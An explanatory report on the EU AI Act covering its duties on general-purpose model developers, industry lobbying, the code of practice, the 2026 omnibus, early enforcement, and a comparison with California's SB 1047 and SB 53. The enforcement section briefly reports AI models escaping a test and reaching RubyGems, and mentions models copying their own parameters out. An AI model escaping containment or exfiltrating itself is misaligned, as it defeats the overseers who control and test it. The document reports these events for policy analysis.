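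The point of copying Fairshake was deterrence, which none of these comparisons would measure. To measure it, researchers would need to know whether legislators whom a super PAC might plausibly attack became less willing to sponsor safety bills than colleagues in secure seats. Members of Congress and California legislators introduced or announced several strict bills within weeks of the election, so the threat has not stopped everyone, but there is no public record of the bills that politicians decided not to write out of fear.

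## The European Union's AI Act

European companies and investors opposed rules for AI developers with many of the arguments that Americans later used against SB 1047, and prominent researchers disagreed with one another in both debates. Unlike SB 1047, the European rules became law. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and officials have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

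The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree on the text.

### How models entered a law about uses

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, sorting uses of AI by risk. Its *AI Act* page still describes four levels. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. It imposes few or no duties on most other uses. This approach is close to what Andrew Ng recommends.

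A general-purpose model did not fit this scheme because it has no single intended use. A small company that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have to meet the requirements, though only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, member governments agreed to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 Parliament went further and voted for duties on every foundation model, including an assessment of foreseeable risks.

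OpenAI had lobbied against this. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Sam Altman asked the US Congress for regulation in May 2023. That same month, he said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days.

### The executives' letter of June 2023

Two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter against the version it had passed (Shin, 2023). In the letter, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*, they objected to heavy regulation of foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw from European AI.

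Yann LeCun signed the letter, and the list of signatories gives his positions at Meta and New York University. A Lincoln Daily News story contrasted him with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed earlier letters about AI's dangers.

The letter LeCun signed called for more regulation than he usually supports. The signers accepted a duty of care in developing models and wrote that lawmakers must enforce safety testing before release. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert body to work out the details, much as Bengio proposed a year later. Signers of a joint letter don't necessarily agree with every sentence, but LeCun's and Bengio's written positions were closer than their public arguments suggest.

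The list of signatories identified Cédric O, one of the letter's three organizers, only as France's former digital minister, but he was also an adviser to Mistral and owned shares in it. A second organizer, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, ran a venture capital firm that had just invested in Mistral. Mistral's three founders signed under the company's name.

### Three governments against binding rules

In November 2023 Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had made progress with a tiered approach that set stricter requirements for more powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Germany, France and Italy then opposed it in a joint paper. They rejected any statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported.

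Under the plan from France, Germany and Italy, developers would publish model cards, short documents with information about each model. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first. Without penalties, a mandatory code constrains a company little more than a voluntary one. The governments' reason, quoted by TechInformed, was that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Ng made the same argument to the US Senate a few weeks later.

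Mistral and a German developer, Aleph Alpha, had pressed their governments to take this position. Both governments had a reason to listen because they wanted a European competitor to the American companies. Mistral also had unusually good access to the French government through O, who had been a minister until 2022. The magazine *Capital* reported in December 2023 that he had paid €176 for Mistral shares that were by then worth about €23 million.

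Mistral announced Andreessen Horowitz's investment on 11 December, three days after negotiators had agreed on the Act, so it came too late to explain the governments' position. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in the company. The deal annoyed members of Parliament who had heard for months that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American technology.

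Researchers also argued for binding duties. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute argued in a brief, backed by more than 50 experts and organizations, that developers should not be able to pass responsibility to their customers with a disclaimer. Many of the brief's supporters, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, worried about discrimination and the treatment of workers and rejected talk of extinction. The case for regulating developers in Europe therefore did not depend on Hinton's forecasts. On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that people would regard an Act without foundation models as "a historic failure".

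The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the requirements, and the negotiators settled on a version of it.

### What the Act requires of developers

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give useful information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also:

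- test the model, including with simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This is broader than SB 1047's definition of critical harm, which did not include harm to fundamental rights.

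A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Models that reach the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. This power addresses Governor Newsom's complaint that a computation test misses small but dangerous models, but it makes the law less predictable.

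When negotiators chose the figure, the Commission thought that only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded it. No European company's model did, which probably made the compromise easier for Paris and Berlin to accept. That reassurance was temporary because training runs were growing so quickly.

Under the AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's parameters under a free and open license does not have to prepare technical documentation or information for other companies. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so it helps universities and small developers but not a company that wants to publish a frontier model. LeCun's worry that regulation will discourage such publication also applies to the Act, although the Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce risks, not to guarantee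 that nobody misuses a copy.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a developer under the Act. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁵, close to the figure SB 1047 used for fine-tuning.

### The code of practice

The Act's duties are short and general, so a voluntary code, published by the Commission on 10 July 2025, explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code can show compliance by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its third chapter,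 on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic risk.

A company that follows the safety chapter writes a framework for managing risks, gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model and normally has outside evaluators test it. The company also reports any serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. The rules on outside testing and breach reporting are stricter than those in California's SB 53.

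The industry's first reaction to the code of practice was unenthusiastic. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon, still considered the code's burden disproportionate. Both companies signed it within weeks. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Mistral's chief executive had just joined dozens of other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, including its rules for models.

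Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty and that it went far beyond the Act. A code can contain more than the law behind it, which is a reasonable ground for not signing. But refusing gained Meta little, because the Act applies to it anyway and the Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more questions. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it evidently did not object to testing for catastrophic risks.

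### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. It was responding to complaints that regulation was making Europe less competitive. The AI part has been in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), from a Spanish law firm, lists the main changes:

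- Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.
- Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products wait until August 2028.
- The Act now bans AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material.
- Some simplified rules for small companies extend to slightly larger ones.
- The AI Office supervises most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

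None of these changes reduces the duties on model developers. Europe has therefore postponed its rules on uses of AI, the kind that Ng and many investors prefer, while its rules on developers have gone ahead on schedule. One reason may be that the high-risk rules rely on technical standards that were not ready, whereas the code of practice was. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She had criticized the requirements for high-risk systems as excessive and thinks Brussels has only given itself more time. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate omnibus covering privacy and other data laws was still before the legislators in July.

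### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model and its source code, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion.

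The AI Office has few staff for such powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so the unit had about one person per company.

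The summer's incidents also exposed legal uncertainty about when the Act applies to a model. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission said that a developer's duties begin with the large pretraining run and last until the model's retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. Ordering a model's withdrawal from the market would have little effect if the company has only used it in its own tests. An order to keep such a model off the internet would be more effective, if the office has the power to issue one.

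Reporting has not worked reliably either. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed. Stuart Russell and others urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check those declarations.

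### Why Europe and California reached different results

| | AI Act | SB 53 (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Reducing risk | A legal duty, which officials can enforce | Developers describe and follow their own methods |
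| Power to remove a model | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act is closer to SB 1047 than to the law California eventually passed, and its fines can be larger than those in either measure. A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined €300 million.

Institutions partly explain why the AI Act passed and SB 1047 did not. Newsom could veto SB 1047 by himself, but no European leader could block the Act alone. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 percent, but they still needed a fourth government. They would also have had to reject the rest of the Act, including rules on hiring and facial recognition that had taken years to negotiate. SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with frontier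 AI, so vetoing it meant giving up little else.

Timing also helped. ChatGPT appeared while the Act was already moving through Parliament, and adding a chapter to it was easier than starting a new bill. Negotiators also wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. Legislators reopened the Act in 2026, when competitiveness was a much larger concern, but did not change the duties on models, which suggests that support for those duties did not depend on a brief moment of alarm.

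**The industry's place in the economy** is harder to judge as an explanation. California has most of the leading AI companies and collects taxes from them, while Europe mostly regulates companies based elsewhere. Within Europe, France and Germany resisted after their own developers complained, which fits the explanation. Italy fits less well because it also resisted but had no developer of comparable importance. New York is also a poor fit because few frontier developers have their headquarters there, yet Governor Hochul also insisted on replacing a strict bill with something like SB 53.

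The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they help rule out simple explanations. Industry opposition and a public split among famous researchers occurred in both places, so neither is enough to defeat duties on developers. The outcomes also don't show that Europeans believed the warnings of catastrophe more than Californians did, since many supporters of the European rules were concerned about other harms.

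The comparison also can't show whether such duties damage innovation. The executives predicted in 2023 that investors would leave, but Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began. Mistral is only one company, however, and European governments were eager to help it. Nobody can count the start-ups that founders chose to build elsewhere, and Europe was far behind the United States in frontier AI before the Act existed.
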